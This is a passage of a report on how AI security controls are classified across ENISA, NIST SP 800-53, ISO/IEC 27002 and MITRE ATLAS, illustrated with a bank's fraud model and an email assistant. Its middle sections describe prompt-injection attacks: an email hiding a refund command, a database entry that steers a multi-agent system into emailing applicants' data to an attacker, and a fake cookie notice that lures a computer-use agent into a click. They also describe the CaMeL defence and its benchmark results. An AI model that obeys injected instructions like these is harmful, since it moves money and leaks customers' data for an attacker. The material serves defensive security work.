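The three-way division makes it easy to miss controls that are both organisational and ML-specific, such as teaching staff about poisoning. When the bank relied on handwritten rules, a wrong label on an old payment was a bookkeeping error. Now that a model learns from those labels, a wrong one can change which payments the bank stops, so the people who enter them need to know that somebody might want to deceive them. ENISA lists this training in its ML-specific group, so a security officer who works through the organisational group won't find it. A data scientist who works through the ML-specific group will, but may not have the authority to make other departments attend.

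The conventional processes come from all three of ENISA's groups. They include three that ENISA calls "technical", although people carry them out. Publishing less about the model is also a conventional process, because the bank would have kept its handwritten rules secret too.

### ENISA's rule for finding examples

ENISA's groups can also be checked against its rule for the annex on implementation. Examples for conventional controls should come from the standards, and examples for ML-specific controls should come from research. The table shows how many examples actually came from each source.

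| ENISA's group | ISO or NIST | Research | Blank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational | 11 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Technical | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Specific to ML | 3 | 12 | 1 | 16 |

The 12 include federated learning and the use of less easily transferable models, for which ENISA cites papers without naming a technique. The blank entries are for assessing a model's exposure and making sure the model suits the conditions it will operate in. Of the 35 controls with a source, 30 follow the rule.

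Three of the five exceptions are ML-specific controls with examples from the standards. For awareness training, the annex suggests organising sessions and reporting cyber risks locally. For keeping components secure over time, it suggests regular audits followed by an action plan. For publishing less about the model, it suggests a policy on classifying information. None of these examples mentions ML, so the bank could satisfy the annex with a training session about passwords that doesn't cover poisoned labels. The bank can learn from a standard how to run a course or an audit, but for an ML-specific process it also needs somebody who follows the research and knows what to include.

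The other two exceptions, checking all the data the model uses and removing suspicious training samples, are technical controls with examples from research. The annex lists the same techniques for both, including RONI, which rejects data that makes a retrained model worse. RONI would be meaningless for handwritten rules, so removing suspicious samples belongs with the ML-specific mechanisms. Checking data is harder to place because ENISA's definition combines general checks with ML-specific ones. A payroll department could also verify the source, format and integrity of its data, but it would have no use for measuring how each batch affects a model. Splitting the control into general data checks and ML-specific tests would solve the problem.

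A weakness of the rule is that a control can change category even if the work involved stays the same. For example, adversarial training would become a conventional control if a standard described it.

### Mechanism, asset and threat

At least three other criteria can determine whether a control is ML-specific: how it works, what it protects and which threat it counters. These criteria give the same result for many controls. Adversarial training, for instance, is ML-specific by all three. The classification of the four controls below depends on which criterion is used.

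| Control | Mechanism | Asset protected | Threat answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-based access to training data | Conventional | ML-specific | Both |
| Hidden confidence scores | Conventional | ML-specific | ML-specific |
| Bandwidth limits around weights | Conventional | ML-specific | Conventional |
| Restricted permissions for an assistant that reads email | Conventional | Conventional | ML-specific |

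Role-based access control works the same way for training data as for a payroll file. At a bank, it protects a fraud model's training data against a thief who wants to sell customer records, which is an ordinary security threat, and against an analyst who wants to poison the data by changing labels, which is a threat specific to machine learning. The control is also both organisational and technical, since managers decide who gets which role and software enforces the decision.

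A programmer can hide confidence scores by removing one number from the reply that the bank's system sends to shops. Many websites similarly don't show whether the user name or the password was wrong. ENISA describes hiding the scores as applying "basic cybersecurity hygiene rules" but classifies it as an ML-specific control, probably because the scores help attackers with evasion and oracle attacks.

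Bandwidth limits slow the theft of a large file. A film studio could use them to protect an unreleased film, so when they protect a model, only the asset is related to ML.

The asset is the least useful of the three criteria, because classifying controls by asset would make a guard at a data centre an ML-specific control once the data centre held a model. The threat is more useful, but a control such as role-based access control addresses several threats, only some of which are specific to ML.

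Classifying a control by its mechanism gives a single answer in all four cases. The mechanism is a good guide to who can build the control, but it reveals little about what the control has to withstand. Any programmer can remove the score from the bank's replies, but it takes someone who understands oracle attacks to work out how much a fraudster can still learn from approvals and refusals alone. A bank therefore needs to know both the mechanism and the threat. The email assistant is the clearest example of why both matter.

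### Permissions for an assistant that reads email

Suppose the bank's assistant reads customers' emails about disputed payments and has tools to look up payments, send emails and issue refunds. A fraudster could write an email with a hidden command to refund 5,000 euros. Defences that developers train into a language model or attach to it have done badly against adaptive attacks, so the bank shouldn't rely on the assistant to ignore the command. The bank can instead remove the assistant's refund tool, just as it would restrict a new employee's account.

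However, the assistant has to send emails to do its job, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a system permits email, an injected prompt can still use a plausible message to send sensitive data. The bank wants to let the assistant send Ms Novak her own payment details but not send them to a stranger, and a simple permission covering the whole email tool can't make that distinction.

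CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, can make it. The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning". The design builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to divide the work between two language models, one that plans and one that reads. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the parts fit together. At the bank, an employee might ask the assistant to find the payment that Ms Novak disputes in her latest email and to send her the details:

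1. The planning model sees the employee's request and a description of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, extracts the date and amount, looks up the payment and sends the details to Ms Novak.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. The reading model extracts the date and amount. It has no tools, so a hidden command can at worst make it return a wrong date or amount.
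4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value calculated from other values takes account of their tags.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter applies a policy, a small function that checks the tool, the values and their tags, and then allows or blocks the action.

The division between the two models prevents the email from adding a step to the program, but a false value can still pass through a legitimate step. If the email causes the reading model to return the date and amount of another customer's payment, the program will look up that payment. The tags show that Ms Novak isn't allowed to read it, so a suitable policy stops the message.

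Much of CaMeL's design comes from older security work. Nikolaou and colleagues trace the tagging to security research from 1977 and 1982, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) presents CaMeL as an application of classical software security principles. In *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025), the security specialist Bruce Schneier said it seemed an important advance and quoted a description of it as a system that treats language models as untrusted components. CaMeL is therefore mostly a classic technical control in its mechanism, although it addresses an ML-specific threat.

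It only partly fits that group. If the bank replaced the assistant with a handwritten program, it could keep the tags and policies but would no longer need one model to plan and another to read.

### How well CaMeL works, and what it costs

AgentDojo, the benchmark for prompt injections against AI agents, includes both attacks and 97 ordinary tasks. In an adapted run of CaMeL on this benchmark, *SecureClaw* (2026) found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the ordinary tasks. The paper's own competing system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. *AgentSys* (2026) reported similar results for CaMeL with the small model GPT-4o-mini. No attacks succeeded, and CaMeL completed about 30% of ordinary tasks, less than half the share completed without any defence.

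Both papers promote a rival system, so their researchers had less reason to optimise CaMeL than their own designs. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* had described CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an undefended agent's. Model choice and set-up probably explain part of the difference.

Zero successes in 629 attempts implies a true success rate below about 0.5%, at the 95% confidence level, but only for attacks like those in the sample, and an attacker can write new ones. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested ten defences on five models with attacks that adapted to each defence. With GPT-4o-mini, the PIGuard filter stopped all the standard attacks but let through 28% of the adapted ones. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. Rewording a malicious email does little to defeat it, because its interpreter bases decisions on where a value came from, not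 on how the text sounds. But CaMeL also reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models.

CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for more capable models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested it with five models on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which one agent coordinates four specialised ones. The share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Completion falls partly because the planning model has to write the whole program before it sees any result. An ordinary agent can look at what a database returns and then decide how to read it, but for CaMeL the researchers first had to add a full description of each tool's output.

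These figures probably understate the drawbacks of full protection, because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies, testing only the separation between planning and reading. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), switching on the policies halves CaMeL's usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. A bank that wants to control where payment details go would need those policies.

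Even with better models, CaMeL won't be able to complete every task, because in some tasks the instructions are in the untrusted text. If an employee tells the assistant to do whatever Ms Novak's email asks, the planning model can't write a program without reading the email, which CaMeL forbids. Such requests are also the most dangerous for an undefended agent. When Ma and colleagues ran the standard attack against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, it succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user had left the choice of action to outside content. The rate was no higher than 63.9% where the user had at least named the action. The bank could have the assistant summarise Ms Novak's requests and let an employee choose which to carry out. This would be slower, but a person would make the decision the fraudster wants to influence.

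### Where the protection ends

CaMeL protects a single agent, but the protection can fail when agents pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL. One read a database, one sent notifications and one coordinated the other two. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, but a database entry contained an instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

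The database agent and the coordinating agent both correctly handled the entry as data. But the coordinating agent then included its summary, which contained the malicious instruction, in its request to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the request as coming from a trusted user and wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and the attacker.

To fix this, Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each request two parts, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the receiving agent's planning model cannot see. They compared the designs on a version of AgentDojo for several agents:

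| Defence | Average success rate of attacks |
|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| CaMeL with the two-part requests | 0.0% |

On AssetOpsBench, the two-part requests reduced task completion by another 3.2 percentage points on average. The 12.9% comes almost entirely from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, although the researchers warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might have succeeded. CaMeL may therefore do little against ordinary attacks for a bank with a recent model. It is mainly useful for limiting the damage from an attack that the model doesn't resist.

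An attacker may also be able to choose which of the program's existing steps the agent runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planning model has to include steps in advance for whatever might appear, such as closing a cookie notice. An advertisement that imitates a cookie notice can then get the agent to click on it and open a malicious website, even though the agent is still following its program. A policy can't easily prevent this, because the same click might close a notice on one page and delete a file on another. The adapted system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

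CaMeL's tags can fail to mark secret information. Garby and colleagues give an example that security researchers have known for decades, in which a program records that a customer is rich, then corrects the record if the balance turns out to be small. CaMeL marks the record as secret only if the program makes the correction. If the balance is large, the program skips that step and the record stays unmarked, so a later step may send it to anyone. An attacker's email can't simply dictate such a program, because the planning model never reads the email, but the model might write one by accident. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with a machine-checked proof that rules out this kind of leak, and CaMeL has no comparable proof.

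Policies also check only one action at a time. The bank may want a manager to review every refund before the day ends, but nobody can check that when the refund is made. Nikolaou and colleagues' addition to CaMeL checks the whole program before it runs. If a required step is missing, it sends the planning model a description of the problem so that the model can try again.

### When a wrong category does harm

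Putting a control in the wrong group causes problems when the group determines who is responsible for the control or how they test it. If the bank uses the three groups only as headings in a document, a misplaced control does no harm because people will still find it.

Suppose the bank gives all of ENISA's technical controls to its security engineers. They can verify the source and integrity of each week's transactions, but they may not know how to judge whether a batch of data has made the model worse. If the data scientists assume that cleaning the data is now the engineers' job, nobody does it. If the bank makes the data scientists responsible for awareness training, along with the other ML-specific controls, they could train only one another, and the clerks who label payments would not learn about poisoning.

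Responsibility can also fall between companies. OWASP AI Exchange distinguishes three ways of obtaining a model:

| How the organisation gets its model | What it is responsible for |
|---|---|
| Uses a model that a supplier runs | Its own application, prompts, data, tool permissions and monitoring |
| Runs a model that somebody else made | All of that, plus choosing the model, checking its files, and isolating and updating the system |
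| Trains or adapts a model | All of that, plus the training data, the evaluation and the decision to release |

The organisation that uses a model always has to decide what the model's tools may do. A bank that regards prompt injection as an ML problem might leave it to the language model's supplier, which can train the model to resist malicious emails but doesn't know that the bank has connected a refund tool. OWASP AI Exchange notes that one product often combines models from several sources, and advises organisations to record who is responsible for each component instead of giving the whole product one label. The bank's record might name the supplier as responsible for training the model, a security engineer for setting the tools' permissions and the head of customer service for deciding which tools the assistant needs.

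The right test also depends on the control. To test a filter for malicious emails, the bank needs somebody to keep rewriting the emails until one gets through, and the result is a success rate. To test whether the assistant can issue refunds, an engineer can log in with the assistant's account and try to issue one. If the attempt is refused, the bank doesn't need to repeat the test until somebody changes the permissions.

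Testing CaMeL only as a filter or only as ordinary access control is not enough. Rewording emails, as one would to test a filter, might reveal very little, since the wording hardly matters. Checking each agent's permissions separately, as one might for ordinary access control, can miss an attack that passes between agents. In the experiment with the job applicants, a tester who did this would have found all three agents secure and missed the request that carried the attacker's instruction from one to the next.

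## How the categories map onto ISO and NIST control catalogues

A large bank has usually assigned its security work before it trains its first model. Because it follows a control catalogue such as ISO/IEC 27002 or NIST SP 800-53, it already has staff who scan software for flaws and run security awareness training. To use ENISA's list of 37 controls, the bank has to work out which ones its catalogue already covers and which still have no owner.

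### Management, operational and technical controls

NIST SP 800-53 sorts its controls into families, each on one topic. Up to Revision 3 (2009), it also assigned every family to one of three classes: management, operational or technical. Management controls dealt with risk and with running the security programme. Operational controls, such as awareness training, were carried out mainly by people, and technical controls, such as checking passwords, mainly by computer systems. Risk Assessment was a management family, Incident Response was operational and Access Control was technical.

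NIST's management and operational controls together roughly correspond to ENISA's organisational group, and its technical controls to ENISA's technical group. Like ENISA, NIST had difficulty with controls that fit more than one group. It assigned each family to a class based on the dominant character of the family's controls, and conceded that many individual controls would fit several classes. For example, it classed System and Information Integrity as operational, although software mostly carries out two of that family's main controls, malware protection and system monitoring.

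Revision 4 (2013) kept the families and dropped the classes. The overlap is the most likely reason, since nobody could tell from a label on a whole family who had to carry out a particular control. NIST (2013) lists 17 families, plus an eighteenth for managing the security programme. According to NIST, the controls in the eighteenth typically apply to the organisation and not to individual systems.

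NIST went further in Revision 5 (2020), removing from the wording of the controls any mention of whether the organisation or the system must satisfy them, so that they focus on the result. An appendix still records whether the organisation, the system or both typically implement each control. ENISA's scheme has no combined category, so role-based access control has to go under a single heading.

### Families and themes

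Revision 5 merged NIST's security and privacy controls into one catalogue with 20 families. A control's code begins with its family's abbreviation, so RA-5 is the fifth control in Risk Assessment. A number in brackets marks an enhancement, which adds to a base control. SI-19, in System and Information Integrity, covers removing identifying details from data, and SI-19(6) adds one technique for doing so.

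Almost every NIST family begins with a control that requires a policy, followed by a mixture of procedures and mechanisms. Risk Assessment, for instance, contains both vulnerability scanning and the policy that governs it. ENISA would put the two in separate categories.

ISO/IEC 27002 is closer to ENISA's arrangement. Its 2022 edition divides 93 controls into four themes and, unlike ENISA, gives a rule for assigning them. A control goes under "people" if it concerns individual people, "physical" if it concerns physical objects, "technological" if it concerns technology, and "organisational" otherwise.

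| ISO/IEC 27002:2022 theme | Controls | Example | Nearest ENISA group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational | 37 | Inventory of information and other assets | Organisational |
| People | 8 | Awareness, education and training | Organisational, though ENISA lists training as ML-specific |
| Physical | 14 | Physical security monitoring | None |
| Technological | 34 | Management of technical vulnerabilities | Technical |

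ISO's 37 organisational controls match ENISA's total of 37 only by coincidence. ENISA has no group for physical controls, probably because its threat analysis excluded the supporting infrastructure. A bank that used only ENISA's list could therefore overlook physical controls such as server room locks.

Neither catalogue has a family or theme for controls that exist because a system learns from data. ISO's rule would divide ENISA's ML-specific controls among different themes, with adversarial training under "technological", awareness training under "people", and the regular review of security levels under "organisational".

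### Eleven controls in both catalogues

ENISA's annex cites "ISO 27001/2" and "NIST 800-53" without giving control numbers, and it was published two months before the current edition of ISO/IEC 27002. The table pairs 11 of ENISA's controls with the nearest entry in each current catalogue. The letters O, T and ML again show which ENISA group each control belongs to.

"Full" means that the entry as written covers ENISA's control. "Wider" means that the entry would cover the control if the organisation extended it to data, models or attacks that it doesn't mention. "None" means that even the nearest entry is for a different control.

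| ENISA's control | ISO/IEC 27002:2022 | SP 800-53 Revision 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based access control (O) | 5.15 Access control: full | AC-3(7) Role-based Access Control: full |
| Inclusion in asset management (O) | 5.9 Inventory of information and other associated assets: full | CM-8 System Component Inventory: wider |
| Inclusion in incident response (O) | 5.26 Response to information security incidents: full | IR-4 Incident Handling: full |
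| Checking components for flaws (T) | 8.8 Management of technical vulnerabilities: wider | RA-5 Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning: wider |
| Protecting test environments (T) | 8.31 Separation of development, test and production environments: full | SA-3(2) Use of Live or Operational Data: full |
| Removing suspicious training samples (T) | 8.26 Application security requirements: none | SI-10 Information Input Validation: none |
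| Awareness training about ML (ML) | 6.3 Information security awareness, education and training: wider | AT-3 Role-based Training: wider |
| Check for poisoning before release (ML) | 8.29 Security testing in development and acceptance: wider | SA-11 Developer Testing and Evaluation: wider |
| Returning less information (ML) | 8.12 Data leakage prevention: wider | SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration: wider |
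| Differential privacy (ML) | 8.11 Data masking: wider | SI-19(6) Differential Privacy: full |
| Adversarial training (ML) | 8.29 Security testing in development and acceptance: none | SA-15(1) Quality Metrics: none |

Seven of the 12 pairings for conventional controls are full matches, compared with one of the 10 for ML-specific controls. The 11 controls are not a random sample, and a different reader might mark some pairings differently. For example, readers could disagree about whether a rule on data leaks already covers a fraud score that the bank deliberately sends to shops.

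Removing suspicious training samples is the only technical control without a match. Input validation checks that an amount is a number and that a date exists, but the fraud ring's payments pass these checks. This supports the view that ENISA should have put sample removal in its ML-specific group.

Differential privacy is the opposite case. Under SI-19(6), an organisation adds random noise to the results of calculations before reporting them, and the control's discussion lists machine-learning classifiers as one use. NIST published this 15 months before ENISA classed differential privacy as specific to ML. The US Census Bureau uses the technique without a trained model, so it could count as conventional in a classification by mechanism.

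Although SI-19(6) is a full match, it leaves the hard decision of choosing ε to the bank. A bank could satisfy the control's wording with a value that gives its customers almost no privacy guarantee.

For adversarial training, "none" means only that neither catalogue names the technique. Revision 5 concentrates on results, and achieving a result can require a technique that the catalogue doesn't name. Under SA-15(1), the bank could set a minimum share of altered payments that a model must stop before it is released, and its data scientists might find that they can reach that minimum only with adversarial training. But someone has to know enough about evasion to choose the altered payments and set the share, and the control has no guidance on either.

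### How an overlay works

NIST is writing overlays, which adapt existing controls to one kind of system, instead of adding a control family for ML. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* gives two reasons: organisations can manage risks to AI with methods similar to those for any other software, and many already use SP 800-53.

The most detailed example so far is an annotated outline for predictive AI, which NIST (2026) prepared for a workshop in January. Predictive AI means models that forecast or classify, such as the bank's fraud model. The outline has two use cases. One is a model that predicts when machines will need maintenance, and the other is a model that screens job applicants. The method has three steps:

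1. **Select.** Start with the attacks in Vassilev and colleagues' reference work and find the SP 800-53 controls that counter each one. Then identify those that the organisation should already have, because they belong to NIST's "moderate" baseline, a standard set for systems whose failure would do serious but not catastrophic harm.
2. **Tailor.** Fill in the blanks that SP 800-53 leaves for each organisation, such as how often to run a scan. Where necessary, change the wording of the control or its explanation.
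3. **Supplement.** Add technical guidance, references and related controls from outside SP 800-53.

The outline discusses 11 controls, five of which are in the moderate baseline, and lists another 48 as candidates. Some of these are only distantly related to ML, such as automatic voltage controls for the power supply. Of all 59, only SI-19(6) has a title that names a technique from ENISA's ML-specific group.

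At least in this early form, the overlay mostly adds explanation to existing controls. In the outline's summary table, all 11 worked examples change the control's discussion, but none changes what the control requires. One of them, RA-5, also fills in a blank in the control.

### Vulnerability scanning as a worked example

RA-5 requires an organisation to scan its systems for known flaws at a frequency it chooses. For predictive AI, NIST assumes the organisation can build on its existing scanners and procedures. The table shows how the bank might apply the entry to its fraud model.

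| Part of the entry | NIST's text for predictive AI | What the bank might do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate baseline | Included | Keep its present scanner and the team that runs it |
| Stage of the model's life | Continuous | Scan the training servers as well as the live ones |
| Frequency | At deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on risk | Decide whether a weekly retraining counts as significant |
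| Discussion | Consider ML frameworks, specialised libraries that change often, temporary computing resources and model files | Add each of these to the scanner's list of targets |

The scan frequency matters most. Suppose the bank scans its servers every quarter, and a data scientist installs a new version of an ML library the day after a scan. A flaw in that version could go unnoticed for three months. Under NIST's wording, the installation would trigger a scan if the bank had classed that kind of change as significant. NIST doesn't define "significant", so the bank should decide beforehand which changes count. For example, it could require a full scan after installing new software or changing the model design, but only a check of the model file after routine retraining.

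The discussion covers model files, which ENISA's examples for the same task omit. But to follow it, organisations need only consider how to include these files, and it names no tool or test. A bank could run its model files through a scanner that can't parse the pickle format and still report that it had followed the guidance.

NIST links this entry to two kinds of poisoning that Vassilev and colleagues list. The link applies to an intruder who exploits a software flaw, but not to the fraud ring.

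### The state of NIST's project

On 20 October 2026, the project changed its name from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, attributes the change to an executive order of 29 September that requires US federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The overlays still cover the same subject, including ordinary predictive models. Older documents use the old name.

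The new abbreviation SI, for super intelligence, is easy to confuse with the code for the System and Information Integrity family, as in SI-4, the control on system monitoring.

The project has five use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant based on a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several AI agents together
- security controls for AI developers

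At the bank, the predictive AI overlay would cover the fraud model, and the generative AI overlay would cover the assistant that summarises disputes. If the assistant could also issue refunds, the single-agent overlay would be relevant too. NIST intends organisations to combine overlays in this way.

NIST does not seem to have published a draft of any overlay yet. In January, it planned to publish drafts of the general introduction and the predictive AI overlay by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, a quarter that ended in June. The project's page still lists only a concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline. NIST plans to finish the whole series in 2027 if it has the resources. For now, a team that wants to use the predictive AI overlay has to work from notes for a workshop.

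### A separate category or additions to existing controls

Writing ML requirements into existing controls helps them reach the teams that already carry out those controls. The bank's scanning team, for example, already owns RA-5, has a budget for it and answers to an auditor about it. If RA-5 explicitly covers model files, the team has to scan them. The same requirement in a separate ML list might reach only the data scientists, who don't run the scanner.

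The method works less well for knowledge that the existing owner doesn't have. SI-4(2) requires automated tools that monitor a system in real time. In its explanation for predictive AI, NIST expects these tools to identify attempts at poisoning and evasion. NIST covers this in one sentence, but researchers have worked on the problem for years without finding a dependable solution. A security engineer who read only the overlay might buy a detector and consider the problem solved. ENISA's separate entry on detecting adversarial examples at least refers the reader to the research.

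Existing headings can also make the new content hard to find. The outline's entry for SC-5(3) mentions altered inputs that harm a model's performance, but SC-5(3) is a control on denial of service, which normally means attacks that make a system unavailable. A data scientist seeking advice on evasion would be unlikely to look there. NIST can reduce this problem by using the attack codes at the end of each entry to let readers search by attack.

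The danger with an overlay, as with a separate ML list, is that it can circulate without the conventional controls. NIST limits this overlay to controls for the specific risks of predictive AI and assumes that the moderate baseline is already in place. The overlay may even list an enhancement without its base control. A small company that started with the overlay would have instructions for extending an access policy it had never written. NIST has said that it will revisit its assumption about the baseline.

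The two methods are compatible. NIST invites proposals for controls that SP 800-53 lacks, so the finished overlay could contain an entry for adversarial training beside the adapted RA-5. The bank could do the same now. Its current owners of scanning, training courses and incident response could keep those controls, with ML content added, and a short separate list could cover the few techniques missing from its catalogue, including adversarial training and the removal of suspicious samples.

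### What ENISA found in the standards in 2023

In *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, published by ENISA 15 months after its list of controls, Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) reviewed how far existing and planned standards covered the security of AI. They concluded that general standards, above all ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 27002 and the quality standard ISO 9001, can reduce many of the risks. Their main argument was that AI is essentially software, so measures for software also apply to AI, given guidance on how to apply them.

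They gave poisoning as an example of what such an explanation could add. Quality standards already contain measures against data manipulation, but don't mention that these measures also work against some poisoning. A reader who searches a standard for "poisoning" finds nothing and may conclude that it has no relevant controls. This is an argument for an overlay, since the controls exist and only need to be explained.

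Bezombes and colleagues also found gaps that explanation alone would not close:

| Gap | What it means for the bank |
|---|---|
| Certificates under ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 9001 apply to an organisation, not to a system | A certificate for the bank doesn't show that anyone has tested the fraud model |
| Standards don't fully reflect the nature of ML, especially in metrics and tests | No standard sets the share of altered payments that a model should stop |
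| Organisations rarely trace data and models through their whole life | The bank may not know which versions learned from a mislabelled payment |
| Defences against evasion and poisoning are still a subject of research | A standard written now might require a technique that fails next year |
| No standard adequately describes the skills that auditors of AI systems need | An auditor may check the paperwork and not understand the model |

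The study is inconsistent about tracing. One chapter describes it as largely unaddressed, but according to the conclusion, several standards and drafts cover it well and the problem lies in practice. If the conclusion is right, actually keeping a register would help the bank more than another standard would.

Better metrics would help with some attacks more than others. Bezombes and colleagues suggest that users who know a model's normal error rates could notice an attack when the rates change, but add that this works better against massive attacks. If the fraud model normally catches 900 of every 1,000 fraudulent payments, staff would notice a large attack that cut this to 700. But if the fraud ring got five more payments through, the model would have caught 900 of 1,005, and nobody would notice the drop from 90% to 89.6%.

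Bezombes and colleagues are most doubtful about continuous learning, in which a model keeps retraining on data from live use. They say such a model is easy to poison because checking data quality in real time is very difficult. The bank retrains weekly, so it has several days to examine each batch. If it retrained after every payment, it would have to make each check in seconds or skip it.

Bezombes and colleagues also noticed that the standards bodies had divided the work much as ENISA had divided its controls. In Europe, one joint committee deals with cybersecurity and another with AI. Both have reason to write about robustness, and Bezombes and colleagues warned that they could produce two sets of standards for it. They recommended close contact between the committees. The bank faces a similar risk, because its security engineers and data scientists may each write their own test for the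 same model.

### Three standards for AI

The two most relevant international standards were both unfinished in March 2023. One of them, ISO/IEC 42001, came out that December. It sets requirements for how organisations manage AI, much as ISO/IEC 27001 does for information security, and organisations can get a certificate for meeting them. Its controls cover policies, roles, impact assessments, data and suppliers, so most belong in ENISA's organisational group. The standard doesn't prescribe defences such as adversarial training.

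ISO/IEC 27090 comes closer to ENISA's ML-specific group. It gives guidance on security threats to AI systems throughout their life cycle and on ways to detect and reduce them. It was at the preparatory stage when Bezombes and colleagues reviewed it, and it had reached a full draft by 2025 but was still unpublished at the end of that year. Because it is guidance, auditors will not be able to certify organisations against it.

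The third document, prEN 18282, is a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, intended to support the EU AI Act. It too was unfinished at the end of 2025. If the European Commission cites the final version in the EU's Official Journal, developers who follow it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

### Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act

Those requirements are in Article 15(5), which applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Such systems have to withstand attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities, and the measures have to suit the circumstances and the risks. For weaknesses specific to AI, the measures must, "where appropriate", prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

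- poisoning of the training data
- poisoning of ready-made components used in training, such as a model from another company
- inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model

The final text goes further than the proposal that Bezombes and colleagues examined in 2023. The proposal mentioned only poisoned training data, deceptive inputs and model flaws, and called for developers to prevent and control attacks, but not to detect or respond to them.

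Conventional controls alone don't satisfy the Act if evasion is a realistic threat to the system, because the Act explicitly mentions evasion. But it doesn't specify a technique, and "where appropriate" leaves room for judgement, so a developer could argue that a limit on queries and a human check are enough for a particular model. Bezombes and colleagues expected this to be a problem because research on poisoning and deceptive inputs was too unsettled for a standard to define what is sufficient.

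Most high-risk duties under the EU's AI Act were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

Article 15(5) probably won't apply to the bank's fraud model. The Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but makes an exception for those that detect financial fraud. If the bank reused the model's scores to decide who gets a loan, the exception would no longer apply.

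## Other ways to classify the same controls

Three published lists of AI security controls classify controls differently, each in a way that usually suits a particular kind of reader. For example, a course that teaches the bank's clerks to recognise poisoned labels belongs under "specific to ML" in ENISA's list and under "Policy" in another, while the third doesn't mention it.

### Dividing by the kind of work

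The closest parallel to ENISA's three groups is in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020). MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, built this catalogue around attackers' methods but also included mitigations, which are controls under another name. MITRE labels them "Policy", "Technical - Cyber" or "Technical - AI". The data file of July 2026 contains 37 mitigations, by coincidence the same number as ENISA's controls. Counting the labels gives these totals:

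| MITRE's label | Mitigations | Nearest ENISA group | ENISA's controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 7 | Organisational | 11 |
| Technical - Cyber | 12 | Technical | 10 |
| Technical - AI | 17 | Specific to ML | 16 |
| All three labels | 1 | None | – |

A mitigation can therefore have several labels, but only setting up an AI red team does. The team's exercises should cover models, permissions, ordinary software and the way people work.

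MITRE avoids some of ENISA's odd placements. It labels two of ENISA's ML-specific controls, user training and limits on what a company publishes about its models, as "Policy". It labels the removal of poisoned training data, which ENISA called technical, as "Technical - AI". In all three cases, MITRE's label is a better guide to who can do the work. But MITRE has no label for AI-specific policies, so a course on poisoned labels and a course on passwords are both "Policy". The two-by-two table of ENISA's controls showed the same gap.

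Some of MITRE's labels are hard to reconcile. MITRE labels an AI bill of materials, which lists everything that went into building a system, as "Policy". It labels keeping a history of each dataset as "Technical - AI", although its description of the bill of materials includes that history. Access limits are "Policy" for models but "Technical - Cyber" for AI agents, although both need managers and software. If the bank gave every "Policy" entry to its managers, they would have to do technical work such as setting up the login for the fraud model's interface.

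A label also does not show whether a control works. MITRE still suggests defensive distillation in its entry on hardening predictive models, which it revised on 31 July 2026, although researchers broke that defence in 2017.

Microsoft uses only two headings, administrative and technical, in a guide that helps organisations assess the security of their AI systems. The guide adapts ISO/IEC 27001:2013, and organisations are meant to repeat the assessment once or twice a year to track their progress. The administrative heading contains a single area, security policies for ML. The technical heading contains seven:

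- data collection
- data processing
- model training
- model deployment
- system monitoring
- incident management
- business continuity and disaster recovery

Much of what Microsoft calls technical is work for managers. They approve untrusted data sources, review the choice of model and make sure that staff rehearse the response to an incident. ENISA treats incident response as organisational. The online version of Microsoft's assessment has no administrative section, so a bank that assigned work under the headings "technical" and "administrative" would give nearly all of it to engineers. The assessment's seven areas are more useful than these two headings, since the first five follow a model from its data to its daily use.

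### Dividing by how widely a practice applies

Eighteen months after its list of 37 controls, ENISA published *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (Polemi and Praça, 2023), which groups security practices into three layers. The first layer is for any computer system, the second is for any AI system, and the third is for AI in one industry, such as energy, health or car manufacturing. The framework is meant to show companies and national authorities which existing practices they can use and what is missing.

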